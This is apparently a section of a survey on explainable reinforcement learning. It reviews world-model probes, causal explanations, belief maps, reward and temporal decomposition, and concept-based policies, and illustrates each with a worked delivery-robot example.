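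Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied probes to two world models trained on the Atari games *Breakout* and *Pong*. IRIS cuts each image into tokens and predicts the next ones, while DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise. Zhang scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variation that they account for. In *Breakout*, simple linear probes scored 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. In *Pong*, they scored at least 0.95 in both models. The probes read the paddle and the game score almost perfectly, but we can learn little about the models from this, because a probe on the raw pixels could read them just as well.

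For the ball's height in *Breakout*, the probes reached only 0.58 and 0.57, so a sentence about the ball's height would often be wrong even when the model's forecast was right. A user who sees only the sentence can't tell such a translation error from a bad forecast.

Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the information the probes read, by shifting its internal state along a direction that a probe had identified. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because the test didn't check whether the predicted ball moved the way the probe implied, and a large enough shift in almost any direction might disturb a prediction.

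### Predictions that come with reasons

A user who is told that the world model predicts a 10% chance of the robot slipping may ask why. Most world models are dense neural networks in which every input feeds into every output, so there is no short answer. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) built a model with far fewer connections, each of which can appear in an explanation.

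The designer first splits the state into named variables. For the delivery robot, the inputs might be the wetness of the floor, the robot's position, its battery level and the chosen corridor. The outputs are the next values of the state variables and any outcomes, such as a slip. A known formula gives the rewards from these.

The next job is to find out which inputs affect which outputs. For every pair, a statistical test checks whether the input still helps to predict the output when all the other inputs are known:

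$$u_i \in PA(v_j) \iff u_i \not\perp v_j \mid \mathbf{u}_{-i}$$

$PA(v_j)$ is the set of "parents" of output $v_j$, the inputs that affect it directly, and $\mathbf{u}_{-i}$ is every input except $u_i$. Suppose the robot takes the short corridor mainly when its battery is low. Low battery will then correlate with slips, although the battery doesn't affect the floor. Once the test accounts for the corridor and the wetness, the battery level gives no further information about slips, so it gets no link.

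Yu and colleagues prove that this rule finds the right links, assuming that no two effects cancel exactly and that the outputs are independent of one another once the inputs are fixed. The second assumption fails in the corridor, where a robot that slips does not advance. A model that treated the two outputs as independent would assign a probability of $0.1 \times 0.9$, or 9%, to the robot both falling over and advancing. The designer would have to merge the two outputs into a single variable with the values "halfway" and "fallen".

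The model then learns how much each parent counts. Each output has its own small network, which gives state variable $i$ the influence weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q)}{1 + \sum_m \exp(k_m \cdot q)}$$

where $k_i$ is a learned list of numbers for that variable, $q$ is a list computed from the action, and the sum runs over the parents. The action gets the remaining weight. If the exponentials for "short" came to 3 for wetness and 0.5 for position, the weights would be 0.67 for wetness, 0.11 for position and 0.22 for the action. With a cut-off at 0.2, the explanation would mention wetness and drop position.

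Because $q$ depends only on the action, wetness has the same weight on a soaked floor as on a dry one. The weight therefore shows how heavily the model relies on wetness when it predicts the result of "short", but not how much wetness contributed on this trip.

Finally, the system simulates the most likely next few steps, links the variables of each step to those of the next, and searches for every path from the present state to a reward. At the first step it keeps only the links into variables that the chosen action affects. In one example, from a version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, the agent builds supply depots. The depots allow it to build barracks, the barracks produce soldiers, and each new soldier earns a reward of 1. The full explanation lists all the changes over four steps. The short one says that building depots will raise the number of soldiers from 0 to 6. To answer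 "why not something else?", the system simulates another first action and reports which variables differ. (It too follows the most likely path, so it would miss the robot's slip.)

To check the links, Yu and colleagues built a small environment with misleading correlations. Their method recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies, compared with 97.0% when learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% when using the influence weights alone, without the statistical tests. In *StarCraft*, the weights alone produced explanations such as that the number of supply depots grows naturally with time.

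Agents trained with the readable causal model did about as well as agents trained with dense models in four environments, even though readable models often predict less well. The causal-model agents learned faster than a model-free agent in two of these environments and reached higher scores in a third.

Yu and colleagues argue that explanations are more faithful when the same model is used to train the agent and explain it, which is an advantage over fitting another model later. But the policy is a separate neural network that picks an action without tracing any chain. The chain describes the consequences on which the policy was trained.

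The missing links are as informative as the ones the method found. In *StarCraft*, more workers bring in more money, but the model had no link from workers to money because the agent had rarely tried building more workers. A user who sees no link can't tell whether the game has no such effect or the agent never tested it. In a lunar-landing task, the model contained no causes for the lander coming to rest. Yu and colleagues concluded that resting was not an important consideration for the policy, but too little data would explain the missing causes equally well.

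The method also depends on someone choosing the variables. The *StarCraft* interface supplies hundreds, and the researchers cut them to six by hand.

### Do causal chains help people?

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of following a chain from action to reward. Its "action influence model" is a graph of variables in which every arrow belongs to an action. A person draws the arrows, and the system learns the equation for each one from the agent's experience. The method works for model-free agents because the graph is separate from the agent.

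A "why" explanation gives the first and last links of the chain, which are the immediate effect of the action and the goal it serves. A "why not" question is contrastive, and the system answers it with a counterfactual. It works out the conditions under which the other action would have been right and contrasts them with the current state. For example, a user might ask why the *StarCraft* agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The agent has one depot, and barracks would have been the right choice if it had three. The system therefore answers that the agent built the depot to have more depots, which serve the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

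Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people, who watched clips of the agent and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct answer scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1, and a wrong answer scored 0. People who saw the causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16. Those who saw only which variables an action would probably increase averaged 8.97, and those who saw no explanations averaged 8.53. Both gaps were statistically significant. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people who didn't see the causal chains had learned almost nothing. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

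People's own explanations suggest also mentioning the later action that the present one makes possible. For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers collected 240 explanations that people wrote of an agent's play. Most mentioned such an action, as in training soldiers in order to attack. The researchers built a system that includes these later actions, and it did better than two baselines in a study with 90 people. The delivery robot could similarly say, "I'm going to the charger so that I can take the long corridor afterwards." A plain list of predicted states would leave the listener to work out the purpose.

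*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), which describes the latest system in this line, argues that arrows tied to actions explain little in games where each side commands many units. For example, anyone watching can already see that attacking units attack the enemy base. The system instead draws arrows between features that experts choose, such as the number of barracks on each side. For each ordered pair of features, the system fits a statistical model to recorded games, raises the first feature while holding the others fixed, and estimates the change in the second. It draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates all lie on the same side of zero.

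In four test environments, the resulting models predicted the agent's actions with 86% to 91% accuracy. A decision tree was more accurate in the simplest environment (94.1% against 91.4%) and less accurate in the most complex (80.3% against 86.0%). CausalXRL built each graph in half a second or less, while two standard algorithms needed up to 8.7 and 23.2 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also present speed as an advantage over Yu's method, but they did not time Yu's method. The steep growth in computing time they cite occurs in algorithms that test each pair of variables many times, holding different sets of other variables fixed. Yu and colleagues test each pair once, so the number of tests grows only with the square of the number of variables, as it does in CausalXRL.

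Eight experienced players tried CausalXRL. They answered all eight prediction questions correctly with its graphs, compared with four of eight when they instead had SHAP scores and could look back at earlier states. The researchers call the evidence exploratory because there were so few answers. One player thought two arrows that formed a loop were a contradiction until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off between two kinds of unit.

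Zhang and colleagues say that their graphs describe the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning. CausalXRL is therefore less directly connected to the agent than Yu's model, which was at least used in training. A supervisor can use CausalXRL to anticipate what the agent will do, but an engineer who wants to know which wrong prediction led to a bad choice needs the agent's own world model.

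### Agents without a world model

A model-free robot has learned that the short corridor is worth 4.29 but can't simulate the trip. It can still keep a record, while it learns, of where its actions tend to lead. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call this record a belief map. For every state and action, the map $H(s,a)$ holds the number of times the agent expects to visit each later state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. The agent updates it whenever it updates the action value:

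$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^{*}) - H(s,a)\right)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ counts the current visit, $s'$ is the next state, $a^{*}$ is the best action there, and $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. This is the standard update rule for action values, with visits in place of rewards.

For the short corridor, the map ends up with an entry of 1 for the first step and 0.81 for the second, because the robot reaches the second step nine times in ten and discounts it by 0.9. Multiplying these entries by the average rewards of the two steps, −3 and 9, and adding the results gives the action value, $-3 + 7.29 = 4.29$. Yau and colleagues prove that this calculation gives the action value throughout training if the map and the values both start as tables of zeros. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, which start with random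 numbers, but the maps still gave readable pictures in their experiments.

The map can show the fall only if it has an entry for it. In a blackjack experiment, Yau and colleagues added states such as "hit and bust" so that the map would include outcomes. For the short corridor, the entry for a "fallen" state would be 0.09, which is the 10% chance of falling, discounted once.

Because the map records what the agent learned in training, it can reveal mistakes that a simulation would miss. One blackjack agent, trained on a small, fixed set of past games, stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated the chance of going bust. Simulating the agent in the real game would have shown that it stopped too early, but not the overestimate that caused it to stop.

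Yau and colleagues argue that, without the record, the expected future can't be worked out later from the action values. In their small example, an agent first moves to one of two states and earns no reward for the move. In each state, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1. Both first moves are therefore worth 2, so we can't tell from these values which state the agent expects to visit.

Their theorem covers problems with several equally good policies, which is narrower than the general impossibility that they announce. The corridor robot has a single best choice. If $p$ is the chance of slipping, the short corridor is worth

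$$-1 - 20p + 0.9 \times 9 \times (1 - p) = 7.1 - 28.1p$$

Someone who knows the rewards and knows that the robot can only end up halfway or on the floor can set this equal to 4.29 and find that $p = 0.1$. But if the wheels can also spin and leave the robot at the junction, there are two unknown probabilities and only one equation. A 10% chance of falling and no chance of spinning gives 4.29, and so does a 66% chance of spinning and no chance of falling.

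Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that, when each action has one certain result and the number of states is finite, the action values for a single goal are enough to determine the world model for almost every reward function. Yau and colleagues' example is an exception because its two middle states have exactly the same value. Such ties are common in practice. For example, in a maze with a reward only at the exit, all squares equally far from the exit have the same value.

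Recovery is harder when actions have random outcomes. If any state might follow any action, the agent must have learned action values for at least as many goals as there are states. If each action can lead to only $N$ known states, $N - 1$ goals are usually enough, which is why one goal was enough for the robot that could only advance or fall.

Letcher and colleagues also provide an algorithm that adjusts a candidate world model until it fits the agent's action values, policy and rewards. They applied it to a simulated two-jointed arm trained on only four goals. The recovered model had a normalised error of only 0.00012, although the action values had an error of 0.57. This accuracy is useful for reusing the agent, but it may make a bad decision harder to explain, because a nearly perfect model can't show what was wrong with the values that the agent compared. Recording the expected visits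 during training is still safer for an agent with a single task in an unpredictable setting.

### When the forecast is wrong

All these methods report what the agent or its model predicts, and the prediction may be false. Suppose that the true chance of slipping in the short corridor is 20%, while the robot's world model still puts it at 10%. The short corridor is then worth

$$-1 + 0.2 \times (-20) + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 9 = -5 + 6.48 = 1.48$$

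The robot should take the long corridor, which is worth 3.851, but it computes a value of 4.29 for the short one and takes that instead. "I expect a 10% chance of slipping, and the short corridor is quicker" is a faithful explanation of this bad decision, and no improvement in the explanation method would make the forecast true.

The robot can make such errors easier to catch by stating how much risk would change its decision. The formula $7.1 - 28.1p$ falls to 3.851 when $p$ is 11.6%, so the robot can say, "I expect a 10% chance of slipping, and above 11.6% I would take the long corridor." The supervisor then knows that the decision is close, and can overrule it if they have just seen someone mop the floor. A program can also compare forecasts with results and raise an alarm when they diverge, but only after some trips have gone wrong.

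It also helps to report how much experience a forecast is based on, because the percentage alone doesn't show this. Suppose the robot has crossed the wet patch ten times and slipped once. Its estimate of 10% is reasonable, but if the true risk were 20%, there would still be a 38% chance of seeing no more than one slip in ten trips. Ten slips in a hundred trips would give the same 10% estimate, but if the true risk were 20%, the chance of seeing ten or fewer slips would be under 1%.

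One common precaution is to train several copies of the world model, as Yu and colleagues did with five. If their predictions about the corridor differ, the robot can warn that its prediction may be unreliable. But copies trained on the same ten trips may all predict the same wrong number.

Overestimates of risk last longer than underestimates. A robot that underestimates the risk of the short corridor keeps using it and slipping, which gathers the data that would correct the error, while one that overestimates the risk stays away and learns nothing more. Its answer to "why not the short corridor?" may rest on a forecast it has not checked for months.

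Errors also grow along a rollout, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose that every step adds an error of $\epsilon$ and multiplies the error already present by $L$. After $H$ steps the total is

$$e_H = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1 centimetre and $L$ at 1.2, the forecast of the robot's position is off by 2.2 centimetres after two steps, 5.4 centimetres after four, and nearly 12 metres after 30. The forecast for the long corridor is less certain than the one for the short corridor simply because it looks further ahead.

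How bad this gets in current systems is the subject of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They studied DreamerV3 and two other world-model agents, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple control tasks. They started each model from an observed situation, fed it a recorded series of actions and compared the codes it predicted with the codes it produced when it saw what really happened. A perfect match scores 100%. (They call an accurate model "faithful", which has nothing to do with whether an explanation reports what produced an action.)

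In one task, the agent must swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. One version of TD-MPC2 received one camera image at a time, along with the true speeds at the start. Its forecasts scored 79.5% after ten steps and 5% after thirty, less than a second of simulated time. The agent still earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 of a version that received the exact state. Someone who judged its world model by that reward would have wrongly trusted its 30-step forecasts.

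LeWM, which chooses actions by planning through its world model, showed the opposite pattern. Working from images, it scored 96.7% after ten steps but earned a reward of only 151. Swinging up the pole takes more than ten steps, so a model can be accurate over a short period and still be no use for the full task.

The forecasts go wrong partly because a single image doesn't show speed. The models' codes represented positions fairly accurately but speeds less so, and the errors were largest when things moved fast. Supplying the true speeds improved the forecasts of TD-MPC2 and LeWM but not those of DreamerV3. For a delivery robot, this suggests more caution about a forecast involving a trolley rolling towards it than about one involving a parked trolley.

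Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a random policy to generate the recorded actions in these tests so that they would cover a wide range of situations. The scores may therefore understate how well a model predicts the results of the agent's usual actions, but they are a fair guide to how well it predicts the results of other actions, which it must do to answer a contrastive question. The tasks were also deterministic, and the researchers present their results as counterexamples, not as a measure of how often world models fail. A builder can run the same comparison on the robot's own model, separately for each number of steps, and have the robot end its forecast where the model stops being accurate.

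## During the choice: selecting actions through readable parts

The supervisor can learn from a forecast what the robot predicts for each corridor, but not how it weighs an earlier arrival against a possible fall. To make that weighing visible, some designers build agents that compute the action from parts people can read, such as a value for each kind of reward, a list of named facts or a written sentence. These designs vary greatly in how much the action depends on those parts. Designers can test any of them by changing only the readable part and checking whether the action changes.

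### One value for each source of reward

The delivery robot's reward has three sources: reaching the door, taking steps and slipping. An ordinary agent receives only their sum, so its value of 4.29 for the short corridor is a total with no breakdown. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping the sources apart. Their agent learns a separate action value $Q_c$ for each source $c$ and takes the action with the highest sum:

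$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

In the short corridor the robot arrives nine times in ten, on the second step, so delivery is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 8.1$. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Source | Short corridor | Long corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8.10 | 7.29 | +0.81 |
| Time (steps) | −1.81 | −3.439 | +1.629 |
| Slips | −2.00 | 0 | −2.00 |
| Total | 4.29 | 3.851 | +0.439 |

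The last column is a contrastive explanation. The short corridor gains 0.81 on delivery and 1.629 on time, loses 2.00 on slips, and comes out 0.439 ahead. The robot chose by adding up and comparing these numbers, so the explanation is part of the calculation that produced the choice.

It is only as good as the separate values, though, and an obvious way of learning them can overestimate what a state is worth. An earlier method called HRA updates each value as if its own source were the only one that mattered. Suppose the robot is one step short of the junction and has to estimate what the junction is worth. HRA calculates the delivery and time values as if the robot will take the short corridor, which gives 8.1 and −1.81, but calculates the slip value as if it will take the long one, which gives 0. The total is 6.29, although neither corridor is worth more than 4.29, because it combines the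 short corridor's delivery and time values with the long corridor's slip risk.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found this fault in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall. Its separate values showed that it expected to collect both the treasure and gold elsewhere, but stepping onto the treasure would have ended the game.

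Their own rule makes every source assume the same next action, the one with the highest total:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^{+})\right], \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

This rule provably converges to the best policy and to the correct value for each source when the agent keeps its values in a table. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but simple networks trained this way in Cliffworld came close to the exact values.

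### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

A table with three rows is easy to read, but the reward for an agent that plays the video game *Dota 2* has more than ten sources. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons that the decision needs. Write $\Delta_c$ for the difference between the chosen action and the rejected one on source $c$, and add up everything that counts against the choice:

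$$d = \sum_{c\,:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

The explanation then lists the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than $d$. For the robot, $d$ is 2.00. The largest advantage, time, is only 1.629 and can't outweigh the slips by itself. Adding delivery brings the sum to 2.439, so the explanation lists both.

A user might ask why the smaller reason is needed. To answer, the method removes the smallest advantage from the set, leaving 1.629, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs what remains, which is slips alone, at 2.00. The full answer reads: "The short corridor saves steps and brings the delivery forward. It took both to outweigh the risk of slipping."

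The method doesn't shorten the answer here, because all three sources appear in it. If the chance of a slip were 7%, the expected penalty from slips would be only 1.40, less than the 1.602 gained by taking fewer steps, so the robot could leave delivery out of its answer.

Each row of the table covers one type of reward the designer defined, so the effects of a single cause can be spread over several rows. A 10% chance of slipping lowers the short corridor's value from 7.1 to 4.29, a loss of 2.81, but the slip row shows only 2.00. The remaining 0.81 is in the other rows. A robot that falls never collects its delivery reward, which takes 0.9 off the delivery row, and never takes its second step, which adds 0.09 to the time row. Part of the short corridor's advantage on time therefore comes from trips that end in a fall. A supervisor who reads −2.00 as the full effect of slipping will underestimate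 the loss by more than a quarter.

Separate values also help find faults in an agent. To help an agent learn a lunar-landing task, the designers had added small "shaping" rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Even next to the pad, where the danger of crashing should have mattered most, these rewards decided almost every action, and the real reward had hardly any influence. The HRA agent in the same task let itself crash because that avoided further penalties for fuel and speed. Its separate values also showed an error that a single total would have hidden. They included large positive estimates for sources that can only give penalties, which the researchers traced to an interaction with the optimiser that trains the network.

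Changing a readable value changes the action whenever it changes which total is highest. If someone multiplies the robot's slip values by anything above 1.22, the robot takes the long corridor. This method needs no labeled data, but the designer has to divide the reward into meaningful parts, and the environment has to report each part separately. Only the values are readable, so a supervisor can see that the robot puts slips at −2.00 but not what in the camera image led to that figure. In an actor-critic agent, separate values for the critic would describe only what trained the actor.

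Saulières counts ten methods that explain an action by expected rewards. Several researchers have combined reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined it with policy summaries in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their user studies, reward decomposition was useful for identifying an agent's priorities.

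### Splitting the value by time

An action value can also be split by when the reward arrives. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, train an agent to output a list for each action, with the discounted reward it expects at each of the next $N$ steps and one last entry for everything later. The list adds up to the ordinary action value, and the agent chooses on the sum. For the two corridors the lists are:

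$$\text{short: } [-3,\; 7.29] \qquad \text{long: } [-1,\; -0.9,\; -0.81,\; 6.561]$$

The short corridor brings a larger immediate penalty and an earlier reward. A supervisor can see this at a glance, but couldn't tell it from the numbers 4.29 and 3.851 alone.

Training on the total doesn't work, because many different lists have the same total. Towers and colleagues instead train each entry separately. The entry for three steps ahead, for example, is trained on the entry for two steps ahead in the next state. They started from Atari agents that others had already trained, which saved most of the training. The converted agents scored 399 in *Breakout*, 1,444 in *Space Invaders* and 2,756 in *Ms. Pac-Man*, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. These scores come from a single random seed, so they are evidence that the change does little harm, but not that it helps. Training ran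 about 10% slower, partly because it also required running the old agent.

In games where each reward is 0 or 1, an entry with the discount removed is the probability of scoring at that step. The *Space Invaders* agent predicted that it would score every 8 or 9 steps. It predicted the next two hits confidently, but its later predictions spread over several steps. Saliency maps can also be drawn for individual entries. In *Breakout*, the ball mattered most for the next reward, while the bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps away.

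The robot's own list is harder to read because its first entry, −3, combines −1 for the step with −2 for the risk of slipping. Towers and colleagues suggest splitting by both source and time, which would separate the two. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) predicts events as well as rewards for each future step, so a robot using it could report a 10% chance of slipping on the first step. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) uses a language model to summarise the list in words for people without technical training. The summary plays no part in the choice, and it can be wrong even when the numbers are right.

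### Policies that must pass through named concepts

Decomposed values leave the camera image unexplained. A concept-based policy deals with this by putting words between the image and the action:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

The concept predictor $g$ turns the image into a list of named concepts, such as "wet patch ahead: yes" and "trolley ahead: no", and $f$ picks the action from that list. If $f$ receives nothing else, the robot can act differently in two situations only if at least one concept differs between them. This ties the concepts to the action much more closely than in the work of van der Waa and colleagues, whose vocabulary described the robot's situation without affecting its choice.

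$g$ has to learn from labelled examples what a wet patch looks like. Earlier methods assumed a correct label for every state that the agent met in training, which can mean millions of labels. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number by choosing what to label and when. Its agent alternates between two phases. It first collects states with its current policy, requests labels, and trains $g$ on them. It then freezes $g$ and trains $f$ by ordinary reinforcement learning. The labels are spread over several rounds because a half-trained robot that rarely leaves the junction would otherwise use all its labels on pictures of the junction. Within each round, the method discards many near-identical frames, trains several concept models on the labels so far, and requests labels for the frames on which these models disagree most.

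The agents earned close to the maximum reward with 300 to 500 labels in three simple tasks, 3,000 in the Atari game *Boxing* and 5,000 in *Pong*. A method with unlimited labels did equally well but used 1 million to 15 million. Ye and colleagues then tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the labeller. Agents trained on its labels reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid tasks but stayed below 25% in the other three, where the concepts included exact positions and speeds. Stronger models have since appeared, so repeating that test makes sense before paying people to label.

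Correcting a concept changes what the agent does. In a task where the agent has to unlock a door, Ye and colleagues corrected only the concept for whether the door was open, and the agent switched to the right action. When they corrupted a fifth of the concept values at random, reward fell, and it rose again as they corrected the concepts one by one.

Many decisions depend on relations between objects. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that extracts objects from the image, computes relations such as distance and speed, and uses a decision tree to choose an action from them. The tree is first trained to imitate a small neural network and then replaces it in play, so anyone who reads the tree is reading the agent's actual policy.

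The researchers used this design to find a fault in *Pong*, one of the most studied games in the field. The computer opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can do well by watching the opponent's paddle. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, an ordinary deep agent could no longer catch the ball, although its saliency maps had looked sensible. The concept-based agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle was visible. The researchers removed the distance between the two paddles from the list of concepts, and the new agent relied on the ball.

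Across nine Atari games, agents of this design scored about as well as ordinary deep agents, or better. But in these tests, a tool gave the agents each object's position and size. A delivery robot would first have to detect wet patches and trolleys from its camera, and it would make some errors.

### What leaks when concepts are missing

Suppose again that the robot has only the word "wet" for floors with a 10% chance of slipping and floors with a 15% chance, and that it meets the two equally often. The short corridor is worth 4.29 on the safer floors and 2.885 on the others, while the long corridor is worth 3.851 either way. A robot that could tell the floors apart would take the short corridor on the safer floors and the long one otherwise, averaging 4.07. With a single concept for both, the robot always takes the long corridor, because the short one averages 3.59. It therefore averages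 about 0.22 less per trip than it would if it could tell the floors apart.

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of confusion to decide which concepts an agent needs. A concept matters if removing it would merge states that call for different actions. Their algorithm measures how far apart two states are by the largest difference between their action values:

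$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

It then picks a limited number of concepts so that the states left with identical descriptions are as close together as possible. If $\epsilon$ is the largest distance that remains between two such states, the loss from using concepts is at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For the two wet floors, $\epsilon$ is $4.29 - 2.885 = 1.405$, and the formula guarantees that the robot loses no more than 281. Its actual loss on any trip is at most 0.439, so the guarantee holds but is far too loose to help a builder judge whether the vocabulary is good enough. Measuring the reward with and without the concepts would be more informative.

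Raman and colleagues made such measurements in five environments. With perfect concept detectors and a quarter of the candidate concepts, their selection method beat random choice and two other selection rules in four of the five. Having enough concepts and detecting them accurately both mattered. Agents that balanced a pole on a cart scored at most 38 on a scale from 0 to 100 with two concepts, and at most 43 with detectors that were 85% accurate. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, they scored 77. In *Pong* and in a simulation of insulin dosing, even 95% accuracy wasn't enough for near-optimal reward.

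An incomplete vocabulary can reduce reward, but the missing information can also get through in the concept values. A concept predictor usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a display might show "wet" for anything above 0.5. Suppose the predictor learns to output 0.7 for the safer floors and 0.9 for the more slippery ones. The policy can then learn to take the short corridor at 0.7 and the long one at 0.9. The robot recovers the lost 0.22 per trip, but the display now shows the same reason, "wet", for opposite choices. The hidden information here is at least about the floor, but the same decimals could just as well encode the battery level.

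Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that, across this whole family of models, a unit that predicts a concept may encode other things too. This undermines overrides as well as explanations. If a unit for wetness also encodes slipperiness, a supervisor who sets it to 1 to mean only "yes, it is wet" would also tell the policy that the floor is very slippery. Almudévar and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes each unit to keep only the information relevant to its concept.

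Simpler precautions help in part. Rounding each concept to yes or no removes the decimals, but several yes-or-no units together can still encode extra information. Freezing the concept predictor while the policy learns, as Ye and colleagues do, prevents reward optimization from pushing extra information into the concepts. Training both parts at once creates that pressure. None of these measures supplies the missing concept, so a builder who stops the leak can expect lower reward until someone adds a concept for very slippery floors.

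### Concepts without names

A builder could avoid labels by letting the concepts emerge from the agent. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) took trained agents for Go on a small 7×7 board, sorted their networks' internal codes into 64 clusters, and trained a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. For the strongest agent, the new policy performed no worse than the original, winning 99.1% of games against a standard Go program compared with 98.5%.

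In 2,500 tests, Pravetz replaced the cluster number with a different one, and the chosen move changed 69.4% of the time. The policy has no other input, so its choice must depend on the cluster, and the percentage mostly measures how often two clusters lead to different moves.

The clusters also have no names. "I played here because this is cluster 16" is a faithful explanation, but it doesn't help until someone looks through the positions in cluster 16 and works out what they have in common. That work might not carry over to another run, because clustering again with a different random seed gives noticeably different groups. One of the agents put every position it met into a single cluster, always responded in the same way and still won 98% of its games, so a high win rate on this board is evidently no sign that the concepts describe anything. The same procedure failed on *Breakout*, where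 the resulting policy played no better than chance.

### Facts and messages in words

Text adventure games are a natural place to try explanations in language because their state is already text. HEX-RL, the agent in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, builds a knowledge graph as it explores. The graph is a collection of facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "tree – in – forest". A language model extracts these facts by answering set questions about the game's text, such as what the player is carrying. The agent sorts the facts into four groups: the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and everything else, such as locations.

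When the agent chooses a command, it computes attention weights, which set how much each fact contributes to its summary of the situation. It reports the facts with the largest weights, using a template to turn each one into a sentence. In the game *Zork*, when the agent took a jewelled egg from a nest, the explanation was "egg is interactable".

That explains why the command was possible but not its purpose. HEX-RL looks for the purpose afterwards by searching records of hundreds of games for steps that depend on one another. It can then explain that the agent took the egg in order to open it. But the sentences produced at the moment of choice have the same weakness as a saliency map. The delivery robot would probably give "The floor is wet" as its explanation whichever corridor it took.

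The facts also constrain the choice less tightly than concepts do. The policy reads the game's original text as well as the graph, so it can act on information that is missing from the facts. If the language model extracts a false fact, the agent may still choose well by relying on the text, and the false fact may appear as its reason. The main experiments didn't test whether altering a fact would change the command.

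Forty people compared pairs of explanations, and most preferred HEX-RL's facts to phrases that another attention mechanism had picked out of the game's text. They found the facts easier to understand and more reassuring about the agent's choice, but these judgements don't show that the facts produced the choice. Over nine games, HEX-RL scored slightly lower than Q\*BERT, another agent with a knowledge graph, averaging 28.2% of the maximum score compared with 30.8%. An agent that used only the text averaged 22.6%.

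Roy and colleagues went further and tried to make an agent depend on its own words. Their method, causal self-talk, is an experimental version of the agent described earlier that reads its stored explanations. The agent moves around five simulated rooms. Each of the four outer rooms contains a duck with a nonsense tag such as "dax", and the agent is told which tag to look for and has to collect that duck. The tags are occasionally shuffled, so the agent has to keep track of which duck is where.

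The usual way to get a report from such an agent is to train a decoder, an extra network that translates the agent's memory into a statement like "the dax is in the red room". The statement may be accurate, but the agent acts on its memory, not on the statement. Roy and colleagues found that feeding the statement back to the agent as an input barely helped. The memory already contains the same information, so the agent has no incentive to learn to use the statement.

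Their solution is to sometimes reset the agent's memory during training to its state at the start of the episode, leaving the agent with only its latest message. The agent then has to learn to write messages that are still useful after a reset, and to act on them. In one version, the agent continues from the message and learns from the reward it then earns. In another, the reset agent learns to copy what it would have done with its memory intact. In a third, it learns to reconstruct the lost memory.

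The researchers inserted a message at the start of each trial naming a random room as the wanted duck's location, and recorded whether the agent went there next. An agent with an ordinary decoder can't respond to such a message, and one whose decoder output was fed back followed it only slightly more often than chance. Agents using any of the three versions of self-talk followed the message much more often, and earned about as much reward as the ordinary agents. Results were weaker when the messages were sentences instead of a fixed set of room labels, and the version that reconstructs its memory hardly worked with sentences.

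The method needs correct labels for what the messages describe. A simulator can provide the position of every duck, but there is no such source for every wet patch in a real building. The messages also have to contain everything the agent needs to choose its actions, because the memory reset erases everything else. Because the researchers reset the memory whenever they inserted a message, the test shows only that the agent can act on a message alone. On an ordinary trip, with its memory intact, the agent might rely on that memory instead. The messages also report only where things are, so a listener still has to infer what the agent intends to do with them.

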